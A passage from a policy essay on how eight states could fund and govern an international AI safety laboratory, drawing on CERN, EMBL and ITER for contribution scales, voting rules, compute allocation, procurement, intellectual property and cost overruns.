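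There is also a minimum payment, which was 1 million francs in 2018. A tenth of Ukraine's theoretical share would have been about 0.7 million, so Ukraine owed the minimum, as did Cyprus, which was preparing for full membership. Croatia and Lithuania each owe exactly 1 million for 2026. A minimum makes sense because every new member adds meetings, accounting and staff work, however small its economy.

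States on their way to full membership can pay in stages. Romania paid 25 per cent of its theoretical contribution in 2010 and 35 per cent in 2011, before it became a member. A new member must also make a special contribution towards equipment and buildings that earlier members paid for. The Council sets the amount, and the money reduces what the other members owe. Without this payment, a state could wait until others had built the machine, then join and pay only the running costs.

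An AI safety laboratory should charge less for late entry than CERN does, because chips lose their value much faster than tunnels do. If the laboratory had bought 300 million dollars' worth of chips three years ago and expected them to last four years, a state joining with a 5 per cent share would owe 15 million dollars based on the original price, but only 3.75 million based on the remaining value. The lower figure is fairer, since the new member will get only one year's use out of the chips. It also makes joining easier, and with more members, more laboratories and companies would use the results.

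### EMBL's rule and ITER's fixed shares

EMBL's founders adopted most of CERN's rule. Every three years, the council sets a scale based, like CERN's, on average net national income at factor cost over the three most recent years with statistics. The council can adjust a member's payment in special circumstances, and the agreement's two examples are a low income per head and a share of more than 30 per cent of the total. A large contributor therefore has grounds to ask for relief but no right to it. This protects it less than the cap in CERN's original treaty did.

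Germany, the United Kingdom, France and Italy belong to both CERN and EMBL, so EMBL's percentages should be fairly close to CERN's, but the sums are much smaller. EMBL's regular contributions came to about 164 million euros in 2025, and a member paying Germany's CERN percentage would owe about 34 million. Because these contributions supply less than half of EMBL's income, the formula matters less there than at CERN.

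ITER does not base contributions on national income. India bears the same one-eleventh of the construction cost as the United States, whose economy is more than seven times as large. The members agreed to split the cost of operating the reactor differently, with Europe paying 34 percent, Japan and the United States 13 percent each, and China, India, Russia and South Korea 10 percent each.

These numbers are in separate cost-sharing documents, not in the ITER treaty. Under the text in the Official Journal of the European Union, members can change them only by a unanimous decision of the council. CERN's shares adjust every year without negotiation, while ITER's do not. China's economy has grown about sevenfold in dollars since the members signed in 2006, and the American economy has roughly doubled, but each country still bears one-eleventh of the construction cost.

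India would accept such a deal largely because ITER members contribute mostly in kind, through their own manufacturers. A government can defend an expensive contribution at home when most of the money stays in the country.

Under the treaty, a member may pay cash directly to the organisation without asking the council. The council can approve a swap of components between members without reopening the percentages, as long as the members concerned consent.

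For an AI safety laboratory, the obvious in-kind contribution is compute. The United States, for example, might offer time on chips in American data centres, and other countries might lend engineers. The hard part is agreeing on what these contributions are worth. Suppose the treaty sets the credit for an hour on a certain chip at 4 dollars, and the United States provides 25 million hours to cover 100 million dollars of its contribution. If the market price has fallen to 2 dollars by the time researchers use the chips, the United States will have received 100 million dollars of credit for compute worth 50 million, and the laboratory could have bought twice as many hours with cash.

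ITER's agreed values work because reactor sections have no market price. Chip time has one, so the eight could credit compute at the market rate on the day of use and let the laboratory refuse any it does not need. They should also be strict about what counts as a contribution, because governments that already fund a national AI institute will be tempted to offer its existing work. If that work counted, the laboratory would have a full set of credits but no additional research.

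### What the eight states would pay

CERN's 2018 scale used incomes from 2013 to 2015, so a 2027 scale on the same calendar would use 2022 to 2024. The table below uses GDP, converted into dollars at each year's exchange rate, averaged and rounded. CERN does much the same for countries without NNI figures, multiplying their GDP by a common ratio of 72 per cent. Applying that ratio to all eight countries would not change their shares. Exact NNI figures would probably raise the American share by a point or two, because the United States collects less in sales taxes than the others.

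| State | Average GDP, 2022–24 (trillion dollars) | Share of the total | Payment without a cap (million dollars) | Payment with a 25% cap (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 27.6 | 56.3% | 563 | 250 |
| Germany | 4.5 | 9.2% | 92 | 158 |
| Japan | 4.2 | 8.6% | 86 | 147 |
| United Kingdom | 3.4 | 6.9% | 69 | 119 |
| France | 3.0 | 6.1% | 61 | 105 |
| Italy | 2.3 | 4.7% | 47 | 81 |
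| Canada | 2.2 | 4.5% | 45 | 77 |
| South Korea | 1.8 | 3.7% | 37 | 63 |
| Total | 49.0 | 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 |

With the cap, the United States pays 250 million dollars and the other seven countries divide the remaining 750 million in proportion to their incomes. Germany, for example, has 4.5 trillion of the seven's combined 21.4 trillion dollars, so it pays 158 million. Each of the seven pays about 72 per cent more than it would without the cap.

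Without a cap, every state pays about 20 dollars per million dollars of its GDP. With the cap, the United States pays 9 dollars per million and the other members pay 35. The South Korean and Italian parliaments would notice such a big concession to the richest member.

The seven might refuse a 72 per cent increase. If they paid only the 437 million dollars they would owe without a cap, and the United States paid a quarter of the total, the budget would shrink to about 582 million. The laboratory would still be bigger than the seven could afford alone, because the United States would add 146 million. A cap of 40 per cent would be a compromise that kept the full budget. The United States would pay 400 million dollars, and the others would each pay 37 per cent more than without a cap.

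Whether the United States needs a cap depends on how the laboratory's benefits are divided among its members. Suppose, as before, that every dollar the laboratory spends is worth 30 cents to each of the eight members. Without a cap, the United States pays 56 cents of each dollar and gets 30 cents back, so it loses by joining. With a 25 per cent cap, it pays 25 cents and comes out ahead, as do the other seven. But larger economies probably benefit more from safer AI, since a cyber-attack on American hospitals or banks can do more damage. If the same total benefit of 2.40 dollars for each dollar spent were divided in proportion to GDP, then even without a cap the United States would get 1.35 dollars for its 56 cents, and every member would get back 2.4 times what it paid.

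The economic case for a cap is therefore weak if benefits follow income, but the political case is strong. The United Nations caps any member's share of its regular budget at 22 per cent, and the United States pays that maximum. Congress is unlikely to accept a 56 per cent share for a new laboratory in which the United States might have one vote out of eight, as it would under CERN's rules. The other members also have a reason to want a cap, because a laboratory that gets that much of its money from one government depends on that government's annual budget, even if its treaty makes it formally independent.

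A country could pay more than the cap through voluntary contributions. The United States might owe 250 million dollars and choose to give another 100 million, as Britain gives extra money for EMBL's databases. The laboratory could buy compute with this extra money but should not hire permanent staff with it, because the contributions can stop at any time.

Another option is to follow the 1953 CERN treaty, whose cap covered only the basic programme. The eight could apply a cap to the core budget but not to optional programmes. If only the United States, Japan and Britain wanted a $100 million programme on securing model weights, the United States would pay $78 million under the income formula. But it would have chosen that programme and could decline the next one.

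The choice of currency for the budget also matters. CERN's members pay in Swiss francs because its 1953 protocol set the budget in the host country's currency, though the Council may ask for part of the money in another currency. A safety laboratory would buy most of its compute at prices set in dollars and pay its staff in the host country's currency. Between 2022 and 2024, Japan's GDP grew in yen but shrank in dollars because the yen weakened. A weaker yen lowers Japan's share of the budget but raises the cost in yen of each dollar it owes.

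Other countries could join as associates on CERN's terms. India's GDP averaged about 3.6 trillion dollars in the same three years, so its theoretical share would be about 7.3 per cent of what the eight pay. As an associate it could pay a tenth of that, or 7 million dollars a year. This would add little to the budget, but it would bring Indian researchers into the laboratory at a price India could easily afford.

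### Whether income is the right base

Income measures what a country can afford, but some people will object to using it to set contributions because, unlike in particle physics, a few countries create most of the risk. The companies that train frontier models are mainly American, and their models can cause harm anywhere. These critics would have each state pay in proportion to the compute on its territory or the revenue of its AI companies, as with a pollution charge.

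The principle is reasonable, but both measures are hard to use. A country's compute can mean the chips located there or the chips its companies own. If an American firm runs a data centre in Canada for British customers, each of the three states could argue that the compute should count towards another's contribution. Private companies own the chips and treat the details as commercial secrets, and no statistical office publishes figures that eight governments would accept. A laboratory could not bill its members until someone had settled these disputes, and they would start again whenever a large data centre opened.

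AI revenue is no easier to measure by country. A company can book its sales in a low-tax country. A search engine or an office program may use AI in every task without charging for it separately, so somebody would have to decide how much of its revenue counts. Governments would also have a reason to favor definitions that lowered their own contributions. They have much less scope to do this with NNI, because they already publish it for other purposes, and changing it to save a few million dollars at one laboratory would distort statistics that matter far more to them.

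Both bases would also discourage things the laboratory wants. Suppose Japan had 30 per cent of the compute in the seven states other than the United States. If those states split 750 million dollars by compute, Japan would pay 225 million, compared with 147 million if they split it by income, and its payment would rise further with every data centre it built. Japan could fairly complain that its universities needed the chips for safety research.

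A cap further weakens the case for a pollution charge. The United States has most of the eight countries' income, compute and AI revenue, so with a 25 per cent cap it would pay 250 million dollars on any of the three bases. The choice of basis would affect only how the other seven divide the remaining 750 million. Those seven have few frontier companies, and a long dispute over how to count chips in Italy and South Korea would not raise the contribution of the United States, the main source of the risk.

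Governments can still make AI companies pay, because the treaty would fix only what each state owes. The United States could raise its 250 million dollars with a levy on companies that train models above a certain size, while Canada could use general taxes, and neither would have to tell the laboratory how it raised the money. A government that chose a levy would define it in its own law and have its own tax office check the figures. The other seven governments would not have to agree to the definition.

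The strongest objection to basing contributions on income is that income takes no account of how much a country will use the laboratory, a problem that concerns the seven rather than the United States. Italy would pay more than Canada, although Canada has a large community of AI researchers and might send more of them. CERN has had the same mismatch for seventy years, and charging by use would be worse because it would discourage members from sending people. Under CERN's convention, a member's payments go only to the programmes it takes part in, so a state that expects to use the laboratory little can negotiate over which programmes it joins.

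## Sharing the facilities and the decisions

With a 25 per cent cap, the United States would pay the laboratory 250 million dollars a year and South Korea 63 million. Both governments would want time on the laboratory's computers for their researchers and a say in how it spends the money. CERN, EMBL and ITER balance votes against payments in different ways.

### Votes and money

Germany pays CERN about 120 times as much as Estonia does, but each has one vote on the Council. Under CERN's convention, a simple majority of the states voting settles ordinary matters, and two-thirds of them can adopt the budget. Approving a new programme, setting the scale of contributions or appointing the Director-General takes two-thirds of all members, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against. Admitting a new member takes a unanimous decision. Members that don't join an optional programme generally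 have no vote on how it runs.

These rules alone would let small contributors outvote large ones, because the four biggest pay 58 per cent of the budget but have only four of the 25 votes. The Finance Committee, which examines money matters before the Council decides them, therefore counts contributions too. According to CERN's *Mandat du Comité des finances* (2022), the committee looks for consensus first. In a vote, the scale of contributions and the annual accounts need the support of states that pay at least 51 per cent of all contributions, as well as the usual majority of states. The budget also needs the support of states that pay 70 per cent of the contributions of those present, and an abstention counts as a vote against. Germany and France together pay 33.4 per cent on CERN's scale for 2026, so they can block a budget in the committee jointly but not alone. Awarding a contract takes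 only a simple majority of states.

The Council does not always apply the contribution test itself. In June 2026, CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026) needed the support of states paying 51 per cent of contributions in the Finance Committee, but only a simple majority of states in the Council. On such votes, large contributors depend on the Council to follow the committee's advice.

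Under EMBL's founding treaty, two-thirds of the states voting must approve the annual budget, and the approving states must either pay two-thirds of the contributions or include every voting state but one. No member can therefore block a year's budget by itself, however much it pays. Changing the programme, or the spending ceiling for a period of several years, takes a unanimous vote. The council's rules of procedure (EMBL, 2025) treat abstentions as if the state had not voted, so a government with doubts can let a unanimous decision through without endorsing it.

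ITER's members have the strongest vetoes. The treaty, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, requires unanimity for the project's total budget, any change in cost sharing, the choice of Director-General and the admission of new members. On most other matters, including the annual budget within the agreed total, the members try to reach consensus and otherwise hold a vote weighted by contribution. The treaty leaves the exact weights to the council's rules. If the weights matched the shares of construction cost and a simple majority were enough, Europe could win any such vote with the support of one other member. As the host, Europe must also consent to decisions on safety and licensing.

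Weighted votes need not be exactly proportional to payments. In Fusion for Energy's *Rules of Procedure* (2015), Germany and France have five votes each, Austria and Belgium have two each, and Estonia has one.

Unanimity protects small payers best, since nobody can raise India's share of ITER without India's agreement, but it is slow whenever one member objects. Majority voting is quicker, though a council that normally meets twice a year, as EMBL's does, still decides slowly. EMBL can hold a written vote with at least 14 days' notice, but a single state can ask to postpone the decision to the next session. CERN (2023) allows its President or any five member states to call an extraordinary session. Five states are a fifth of CERN's members but would be a majority of the eight, so the eight should let any two states call one.

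The table shows who could block a budget among the eight states if the United States paid 25 per cent and all eight voted.

| Rule | Who could block the budget |
|---|---|
| CERN's treaty: two-thirds of states | Any three states |
| CERN's Finance Committee | Any three states; the United States with any other state; Germany with Japan |
| EMBL's treaty | Any three states; the United States with Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom or France |
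| Votes weighted by payment, simple majority | States paying half or more, such as the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom |
| Unanimity, as for ITER's total budget | Any one state |

EMBL's rule suits the eight countries best because no government could block a budget alone. The United States would need one large ally. Italy, Canada and South Korea could block a budget while paying only 22 per cent of it, but only by acting together.

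The choice of voting rule matters even more without a cap, because the United States would pay 56 per cent. CERN's 51 per cent test would give it a veto. Under EMBL's rule the other seven could outvote it, which would make such a share even harder to get through Congress. EMBL's unanimous five-year spending ceiling would address this problem. A state could still lose the vote on one year's budget, but the others could not raise spending above the ceiling without its consent.

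Only states should have votes. Companies might offer the laboratory money, but they should not get a seat in return, because the laboratory would be examining their models.

### Who gets time on CERN's machines

Far more people use CERN's equipment than CERN employs. CERN's progress report for 2025 lists 12,639 users and 2,575 full-time staff posts paid from its budget. Favre's *Overview of the Governance Structure of CERN* describes the users as scientists, engineers and technicians who belong to a home institution and come to CERN to run experiments or help build equipment.

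CERN's *Experiment Committees* explains that a group proposing an experiment first works out the cost, machine time and staff it needs. A committee then reviews the proposal. According to CERN, the Director for Research appoints the committee's chair and about 15 experts, at first for two years. The committee makes a recommendation to the Research Board, which makes the final decision and, as CERN's *Research Board* notes, also sets the accelerator schedules. The Director-General chairs the board, and its other members include directors, department heads and the committees' chairs. The member states decide how much CERN spends, but their delegates have no seats on the board, so they do not choose which experiments get beam time.

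CERN arbitrates when several experiments want the same particles. According to its Research Board minutes (CERN, 2009), representatives of the experiments met the research director and the committee chairs that April to agree on each experiment's share of protons. Nearly all the experiments got at least what they had planned for, but DIRAC received less because it started late and had some downtime. All the users wanted a bigger share the next year, so the board planned another round of talks.

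An experiment also needs a detector, which records what happens when particles collide. Universities and national institutes form a collaboration, divide the detector into parts and build many of them at their own sites. Memoranda of understanding set out which institute supplies what and which funding agency pays. CERN buys some components for the collaborations, such as the silicon sensors and chips for ATLAS and CMS, the two large general-purpose detectors on the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). CERN's *Annual Procurement Report 2025* says the collaborations mostly finance these purchases.

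This arrangement lets countries that pay CERN no membership contribution take part on a large scale. CERN (2025) sorted its users at the end of 2024 by the location of their home institute:

| Location of home institute | Users |
|---|---|
| Member states | 7,704 |
| Associate member states | 602 |
| Japan and the United States, both observers | 2,330 |
| Countries and bodies with co-operation agreements | 1,770 |

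The United States had 2,101 users, more than any member state, and China had 472. About 60 per cent of CERN's users worked in one of the eight states, only four of which are members.

### One site or several

CERN needs its accelerators in one place, but its computing can be spread out. The LHC computing grid links more than 150 data centres in about 40 countries. CERN keeps a copy of the raw data and does the first processing. A small number of large national centres share a second copy and reprocess it as methods improve. Smaller centres, many at universities, run simulations and physicists' own analyses. Each country pays for its centres and pledges part of their capacity to the grid, which sends a physicist's job to a centre with suitable data and free machines. In 2025 the LHC's detectors recorded 252 million gigabytes of data, and the grid ran 1.5 million jobs a day.

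The work of analysing collisions divides easily because each one is a separate event. A centre in Italy can analyse a million collisions while one in Canada analyses another million, and a physicist can add up the results afterwards. Some safety research, such as putting the same questions to hundreds of small models, can be divided in the same way. But a very large model runs on many chips that constantly exchange partial results, so the chips work best close together.

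EMBL lets anyone use its public databases without applying, because serving one more user costs almost nothing. Time on the X-ray beamlines at Hamburg and Grenoble is scarce, so biologists apply for it and experts judge the proposals. The AI safety laboratory could likewise give away its test questions and software, except anything too dangerous to publish, and ration compute by reviewing applications.

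EMBL spread out partly to be near X-ray and neutron sources, but the AI safety laboratory has a strong reason to stay in one place, because thieves might break into any site that stores a private model's weights. The eight should therefore keep private models at a single guarded site and do less sensitive work elsewhere.

The laboratory need not own its other sites. ELIXIR, a European network for biological data, has a hub that is legally part of EMBL, while national institutes act as nodes and sign agreements with EMBL to provide services. National AI institutes could become nodes in the same way and keep their own staff and buildings.

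Governments would still push for more sites. EMBL can open one if two-thirds of the states voting approve, which among the eight means six votes. Six governments could easily agree to vote for one another's sites. The treaty could prevent this by requiring the laboratory's scientific advisers to approve any new site before the council votes.

### Dividing a year's compute

If the laboratory spent 300 million dollars on compute, at 2 dollars per chip-hour, it could buy 150 million chip-hours, equivalent to about 17,000 chips running continuously for a year. The director could reserve 30 million of those hours for urgent work, such as testing a model that a company releases in the middle of the year, and the laboratory could award the other 120 million in advance.

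Its own staff ask for 72 million hours:

- 30 million for interpretability research on a private model;
- 18 million for developing tests for dangerous abilities;
- 24 million for a trial of how well people can supervise AI agents.

Outside groups ask for 88 million hours, a third more than the supply. They want 24 million for each of two large projects and half a million for each of 80 smaller ones.

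The rules guarantee 48 million hours to staff projects and 48 million to outside projects. The remaining 24 million go to the best proposals left over from either group. One panel of experts rates all the proposals, including those from staff, and reviewers don't judge proposals from their own institutions.

The panel ranks the interpretability research and the tests for dangerous abilities highest among the staff projects, and these use up the hours guaranteed to staff. One large outside project and the 48 best small ones use up the hours guaranteed to outside projects. The staff's supervision trial then competes for the open hours with the second large outside project and the 32 remaining small ones. The panel prefers the large outside project.

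| | Requested (million hours) | Guaranteed share | Open competition | Total awarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff projects | 72 | 48 | 0 | 48 |
| Outside projects | 88 | 48 | 24 | 72 |
| Total | 160 | 96 | 24 | 120 |

The supervision trial could still run on the reserved chips, as long as it stopped whenever urgent work arrived. Chip time can't be saved for later, so the hours that chips spend waiting for an emergency are otherwise wasted. For the same reason, a project that starts late, as DIRAC did, should lose its hours to the next project on the list.

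The guarantees protect staff and outsiders from each other. Staff know the machines and probably the reviewers, so without a guarantee outsiders might get little more than the compute that staff leave unused. Staff need a guarantee too, because the laboratory could not hire people for a three-year programme if the programme might lose its compute after the first year.

Some governments would prefer to divide the hours by contribution. South Korea would then control 7.6 million of the 120 million hours and Germany 19 million. Only the United States, with 30 million, could run a 24-million-hour project by itself. This would defeat the purpose of pooling money, which is to do work too large for most of the eight to do alone.

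An annual round would be too slow for modest requests. *CLEAR Facility Organisation and Approval Procedure* (Corsini, 2022) describes a lighter system at a small electron accelerator at CERN. A board of CERN and outside scientists helps approve requests for beam time and judges them by their scientific interest and whether the facility is free. The AI safety laboratory could have a similar board meet monthly to decide on requests below, say, 50,000 hours, worth about 100,000 dollars.

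### Whether non-members may use it

A third of CERN's users work outside its member and associate member states, and CERN has benefited from their skills and detectors. The AI safety laboratory has another reason to admit outsiders, because a researcher in India or Brazil who learns to test models well may make a local developer's product safer, which also helps the eight.

The objection to open access is that it would give states less reason to join. The United States has the largest group of users at CERN but has never become a member. It does pay for its share of the detectors, whereas an outside group using the safety laboratory's compute would contribute little beyond its own salaries. The eight could let anyone compete for compute but limit non-members to perhaps a tenth of the hours, unless their governments pay for more.

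Private models need stricter rules. A researcher's nationality is a poor guide to whether they can be trusted with a private model, so everyone who works with the weights should pass the same security checks, including people from the eight states. Companies will probably insist on this anyway before they lend a model.

CERN's Council can approve co-operation with another organisation or institution by two-thirds of all members, while EMBL and ITER require unanimity. Two-thirds would be a better rule for the eight's agreements with outside countries, since one government's quarrel with a country should not shut out all of that country's scientists.

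### Contracts, jobs and inventions

Membership also brings work for a country's companies. CERN measures this with an industrial return coefficient, which is a state's percentage share of CERN's spending on supplies over four years divided by its percentage share of contributions. If a country pays 10 per cent of the budget and its firms win 8 per cent of the orders, its coefficient is 0.8. A coefficient below 1 counts as poorly balanced for supplies, and one below 0.4 for long-term services on the CERN site.

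CERN's *Member States' Industrial Returns and Statuses* currently lists France and Italy as well balanced for supplies, and Germany and the United Kingdom as poorly balanced. By the end of 2025, only Norway and Israel had a return coefficient below 0.4.

One of CERN's two main ways of correcting an imbalance is the alignment rule (CERN 2023). A bidder offering goods from a poorly balanced state may match the lowest price if its own bid was no more than 20 per cent higher. Suppose a French firm bids 1 million francs and a Dutch firm whose goods qualify bids 1.15 million. The Dutch firm can cut its price to 1 million and take the order. CERN pays no more, but the French firm may be less willing to bid next time.

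The other method is to invite bids only from poorly balanced states. In 2023 CERN did this for eight of its 133 price enquiries, when five states had coefficients below 0.4. Lara, CERN's head of procurement, warned in *Proposed changes to the Procurement Rules* that as fewer states fell below 0.4, competition shrank and prices might rise. She also described a "yo-yo effect", caused by states losing access to these tenders as soon as they rose above 0.4. CERN now draws bidders from the 12 least balanced states.

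Orders from CERN seem to help the firms that win them. AlphaGalileo's *New study highlights CERN’s socio-economic contributions as a global research hub* reports that firms with a first order between 2016 and 2024 increased their turnover by 14 per cent and employment by 13 per cent on average. But firms good enough to win a CERN contract might have grown anyway.

The same calculation would produce odd results for the AI safety laboratory. If it spent 400 million dollars a year on goods and services, including 300 million on compute from American companies, the United States would get 75 per cent of the orders for 25 per cent of the contributions, a coefficient of 3. The other seven members would average 0.33, and no alignment rule could fix that if none of their firms came within 20 per cent of the American price.

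The result also depends on what counts as American. CERN credits a contract to the country where the company makes the goods or performs the service, and it doesn't count goods from non-member states. Under that rule, chips made in Taiwan would not count, while time rented in an American company's data centre in Canada would count for Canada. The eight should leave compute out of any promise about contracts and buy it from the cheapest source that is secure enough. They could keep an alignment rule for the rest, such as buildings, security and software.

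Jobs are easier to share, but it is just as easy to share them badly. ITER's treaty gives candidates' qualifications priority over matching each member's share of posts to its contribution. In a laboratory with 400 staff, a strict quota based on contributions would give the United States 100 posts and South Korea 25. The director might then have to turn down the best interpretability researcher because the researcher's country had filled its quota. Contributions should decide only between equally good candidates.

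The most useful model for inventions is ITER's annex on intellectual property. It separates what people invent during the project from what they bring to it. A member or company can own what it invents, but the member must give the other members and the ITER Organization an irrevocable, royalty-free licence for publicly funded fusion research. For commercial fusion, the member must offer the others a licence on terms at least as good as it gives anyone else. The ITER Organization owns what its own staff invent and licenses it to members in much the same way. Licences survive a member's withdrawal, and licensing to non-members follows rules that the council must adopt unanimously.

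A safety laboratory should be more generous to non-members. Suppose its staff invent a method for detecting when an AI agent is hiding a mistake. If only companies in the eight states could use it, models built elsewhere would be less safe, and people in the eight states would use some of them. The laboratory could license the method free of charge to anyone for safety work and research. Members' companies could still get the best terms for selling products based on it.

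ITER's rules on what members bring to the project would matter most to AI companies. When a supplier's trade secrets are needed to run or repair a component, the ITER Organization gets a free licence to use them for that purpose. It must keep them confidential and pay compensation if it misuses them. The other members get no automatic right to them. A company could lend a model on similar terms. The laboratory could study it, but the company would keep the weights, and the eight governments would have no claim to a copy.

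## Keeping costs under control

ITER's expected cost has risen several times since its members signed the treaty in 2006, and its first experiments are now due about 18 years later than planned. In 2001 CERN found that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) and related work would cost about 850 million Swiss francs more than it had budgeted. EMBL has had no overrun on that scale. The eight states would need a baseline before they spent much on buildings or chips. A baseline is the approved plan of scope, schedule and cost, and managers measure overruns against it.

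### ITER's rising estimates

Governments originally expected ITER to cost €5.9 billion and start operating in 2016 (Feore, *Brussels bets on fusion power*, 2026). By 2016 the estimate for construction was about €20 billion. No one has a reliable total for all the members, but Europe's estimates are the easiest to follow because it publishes the most about its spending.

| Date of estimate | What it covers | Amount | Planned start at the time |
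|---|---|---|---|
| About 2006 | The whole project | €5.9 billion | 2016 |
| 2010 | Europe's share of construction | €6.6 billion (2008 prices) | 2018 |
| 2018 | Europe's share of construction | €12 billion (2008 prices) | 2025 |
| End of 2023 | Everything Europe must deliver | €21.2 billion | 2025 |
| End of 2024 | Everything Europe must deliver | €25.8 billion | 2034 |

The 2010 and 2018 amounts are the fairest to compare because both use 2008 prices. Research Professional News' *Fusion and medicines projects downplay auditors’ concerns* (2018) put the increase between them at 82 per cent, and Agence Europe's *ITER nuclear fusion project could suffer further delays and cost overruns* put it at €5.4 billion. Part of the increase from €12 billion to €21.2 billion is inflation.

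The latest increase in ITER's cost comes from a plan that the ITER Organization presented in June 2024. Its Director-General, Pietro Barabaschi, put the extra cost at about €5 billion. Under the plan, research would start in 2034, according to ITER (2025), and workers would assemble the machine in two stages instead of four. Fusion with deuterium and tritium, the fuel for a power plant, would start in 2039 instead of 2035.

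The European Court of Auditors reported in October 2025 that Europe's cost estimate had risen by €4.2 billion, from €21.6 billion to €25.8 billion in 2024 prices (*Annual report on EU joint undertakings for the 2024 financial year*, 2025). Europe's 45 per cent share of Barabaschi's €5 billion would be only about €2.3 billion. Either his figure was too low, or much of Europe's increase comes from its own parts and the longer schedule.

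The auditors also thought the previous year's estimate had been far too low, because Fusion for Energy, which buys Europe's parts, was still using milestones and cost assumptions from 2016. Governments had therefore been planning their budgets around a schedule that the project could no longer meet.

The schedule also has legal limits. The ITER treaty runs until 2042 and the council can extend it by ten years, but the new plan ends in 2059, so members would have to agree on more than that extension. A French decree also requires the reactor to be operating before April 2037, which leaves less than three years of slack if it starts in 2034.

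Progress reports can mislead when the cost estimate keeps changing. Fusion for Energy estimated that Europe had met 69 per cent of its obligations to ITER by the end of 2024. The agency's *Final Accounts 2025* (2026) gives a figure of 51 per cent, although Europe delivered another section of the vacuum vessel during the year. The percentage fell because the agency divides what it has paid by the estimated total, and it had switched to the higher total in the new plan.

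### Why ITER's costs grew

ITER's reactor core has nine modules, and members make different pieces of each one. For module 7, South Korea made the vacuum vessel section and the thermal panels, while Europe and Japan made the two large magnets on either side. Each piece was the first of its kind, and the pieces had to fit together to within millimetres.

Nuclear Engineering International's *Record performance brings ITER assembly back on track* reports that workers spent 18 months assembling module 6, lowered it into the pit in May 2022, and took it out 14 months later for repair. Inspectors had found that the edges of vessel sections were outside the tolerances for welding, and that cooling pipes on the thermal shields had corroded and cracked. Members had already delivered these parts.

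One late part can also delay the rest. Europe was going to make seven of ITER's nine vessel sections and South Korea two. In 2016 the members moved two of Europe's sections to South Korea, which delivered the last of its four in November 2024. World Nuclear News reported that Europe's fifth and last section arrived in autumn 2026, 16 years after manufacturing began.

Members earn their credits "independently of the actual cost incurred", as Fusion for Energy puts it, so each has a good reason to control the cost of its own parts. Suppose Europe and Japan each agree to build magnets for a credit of 100 million euros. If Japan's magnets cost 100 million and Europe's cost 160 million, both earn 100 million, and Europe pays the extra 60 million.

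The credits do not deal with delay. Suppose Europe's magnets also arrive a year late and running the site costs 400 million euros a year, roughly what the members paid in cash in 2024. Every member helps pay for the extra year. Japan, which covers an eleventh of the cost, pays about 36 million euros for a delay it did not cause. Members therefore have less reason to deliver on time than to keep their own costs down.

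Moving work between members can also be expensive. Europe transferred some of its procurement to Japan and pays for it in yearly instalments. Japan then asked for more money, and in 2014 the two sides settled on an additional €75 million.

Design changes are harder to deal with, because the organisation that orders a change doesn't have to pay the factory. Since March 2015, the ITER Organization has had a reserve fund that reimburses members for changes it requests. Fusion for Energy booked only about €6 million from the fund in 2025, when its operating expenses were €650 million. Either the ITER Organization now requests few changes to existing contracts, or the fund covers only a small part of what those changes cost.

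The 2024 plan makes several large changes, including replacing beryllium with tungsten on the wall facing the hot gas. Tungsten makes the machine safer and cheaper to run in the long term, but the gas will need more heating, so the project needs 48 more gyrotrons, which heat the gas with powerful microwaves. Fusion for Energy has offered to supply up to 16 of them in return for paying less cash. In a written reply to the auditors, reported in Science|Business' *Changes in the scope and milestones for ITER*, Fusion for Energy argued that the tungsten wall and a redesigned building for handling radioactive parts would reduce some important costs. That is plausible, and keeping a worse design just to respect the baseline would be foolish. But the members would have saved money by making the decision before they placed the contracts.

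Inflation has played only a small part. Fusion for Energy estimates that the pandemic and the war in Ukraine added €224 million in 2008 prices, less than a tenth of the latest increase.

Unanimity makes it harder for the ITER council to respond, because any of the seven members can block a new total budget. In June 2024 the council told the project to work to the new schedule, but it did not formally approve the baseline and left the overall cost open. It did not approve an updated overall cost until a year later, according to Fusion for Energy.

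Europe is also in a weak bargaining position, because the treaty lets other members leave but not the host. If the project stopped, Europe would be left with an unfinished nuclear site. France alone pays a fifth of Europe's construction share, or 9.09 per cent of the total, as much as the United States or China. The EU has cut Fusion for Energy's budget for 2021–27 by €1,052 million, or 18.9 per cent. Europe still owes the same parts, so later budgets will have to cover the shortfall.

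### Assembly in 2026

Assembly has gone much better since the new plan. Workers installed the fifth module in May 2026 and the sixth in July, almost six months early (World Nuclear News, *In pictures*, 2026). They lowered the seventh on 25 and 26 November. It was the first they had to fit between two others, with less than 5 centimetres to spare on each side at the tightest points (Voltgrid News, *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift*, 2026). The ITER Organization expects to install the last two by spring 2027.

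The ITER teams have clearly learned from doing the same job seven times. They are ahead of schedule, but the project had only recently pushed that schedule back by nine years. Welding the nine modules into one airtight vessel will also be new work, which usually goes over budget.

### The LHC shortfall of 2001

The CERN Council approved the LHC in its final form in December 1996, with a budget of 2.6 billion Swiss francs for the accelerator. At the same meeting it cut the member states' contributions, and the plan set aside almost no money for unforeseen problems. The low estimate helped to get the project approved, but CERN would have to cover any unexpected costs from the rest of its budget.

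By 2001 CERN had enough bids and contracts to check the estimate against real prices. That September the Director-General, Luciano Maiani, told the member states that the laboratory was about 850 million francs short, almost a year of their contributions. The accelerator was about 480 million, or 18 per cent, over its approved budget, and the superconducting magnets accounted for about 180 million of that. The rest of the shortfall included computing and CERN's share of the detectors.

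The Council appointed a committee of outsiders under Robert Aymar, who was then running the ITER project. CERN also set up internal task forces to look for savings. Aymar's committee reported in 2002 that the machine was technically sound but that CERN was bad at tracking costs. For example, it kept separate budgets for staff and materials, so nobody could easily see what a piece of the accelerator would cost in total. Aymar became Director-General in 2004.

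The member states did not increase their contributions to cover the gap, so CERN had to absorb it in other ways:

- it moved the start of the LHC from 2005 to 2007;
- it cut staff, other experiments and research on future accelerators, and shut its older accelerators for the whole of 2005;
- it borrowed €300 million from the European Investment Bank, to be repaid out of later budgets.

The LHC started in September 2008. Nine days later, a faulty connection between two magnets caused serious damage, which delayed the first collisions until November 2009.

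CERN's nearly fixed income forced it to finish the accelerator without a large bailout. Physicists on other experiments, who had not caused the shortfall, bore much of the burden. The shortfall was also easier to find than ITER's, because CERN was buying most of the accelerator itself and could add up the contracts. At ITER, the bills for one module are spread over several governments.

Borrowing worked because assessed contributions gave CERN a dependable income for repaying the bank. An AI safety laboratory could borrow in the same way for a building that will last 30 years. It should not borrow for chips, because it would still be repaying the loan after replacing them.

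### The corridor for contributions

Even a project that goes to plan costs more each year if prices rise. CERN adjusts its member states' contributions using a cost-variation index, which measures how much its own costs have changed. The index for 2009 was unexpectedly high, and the Council decided not to apply it to the contributions.

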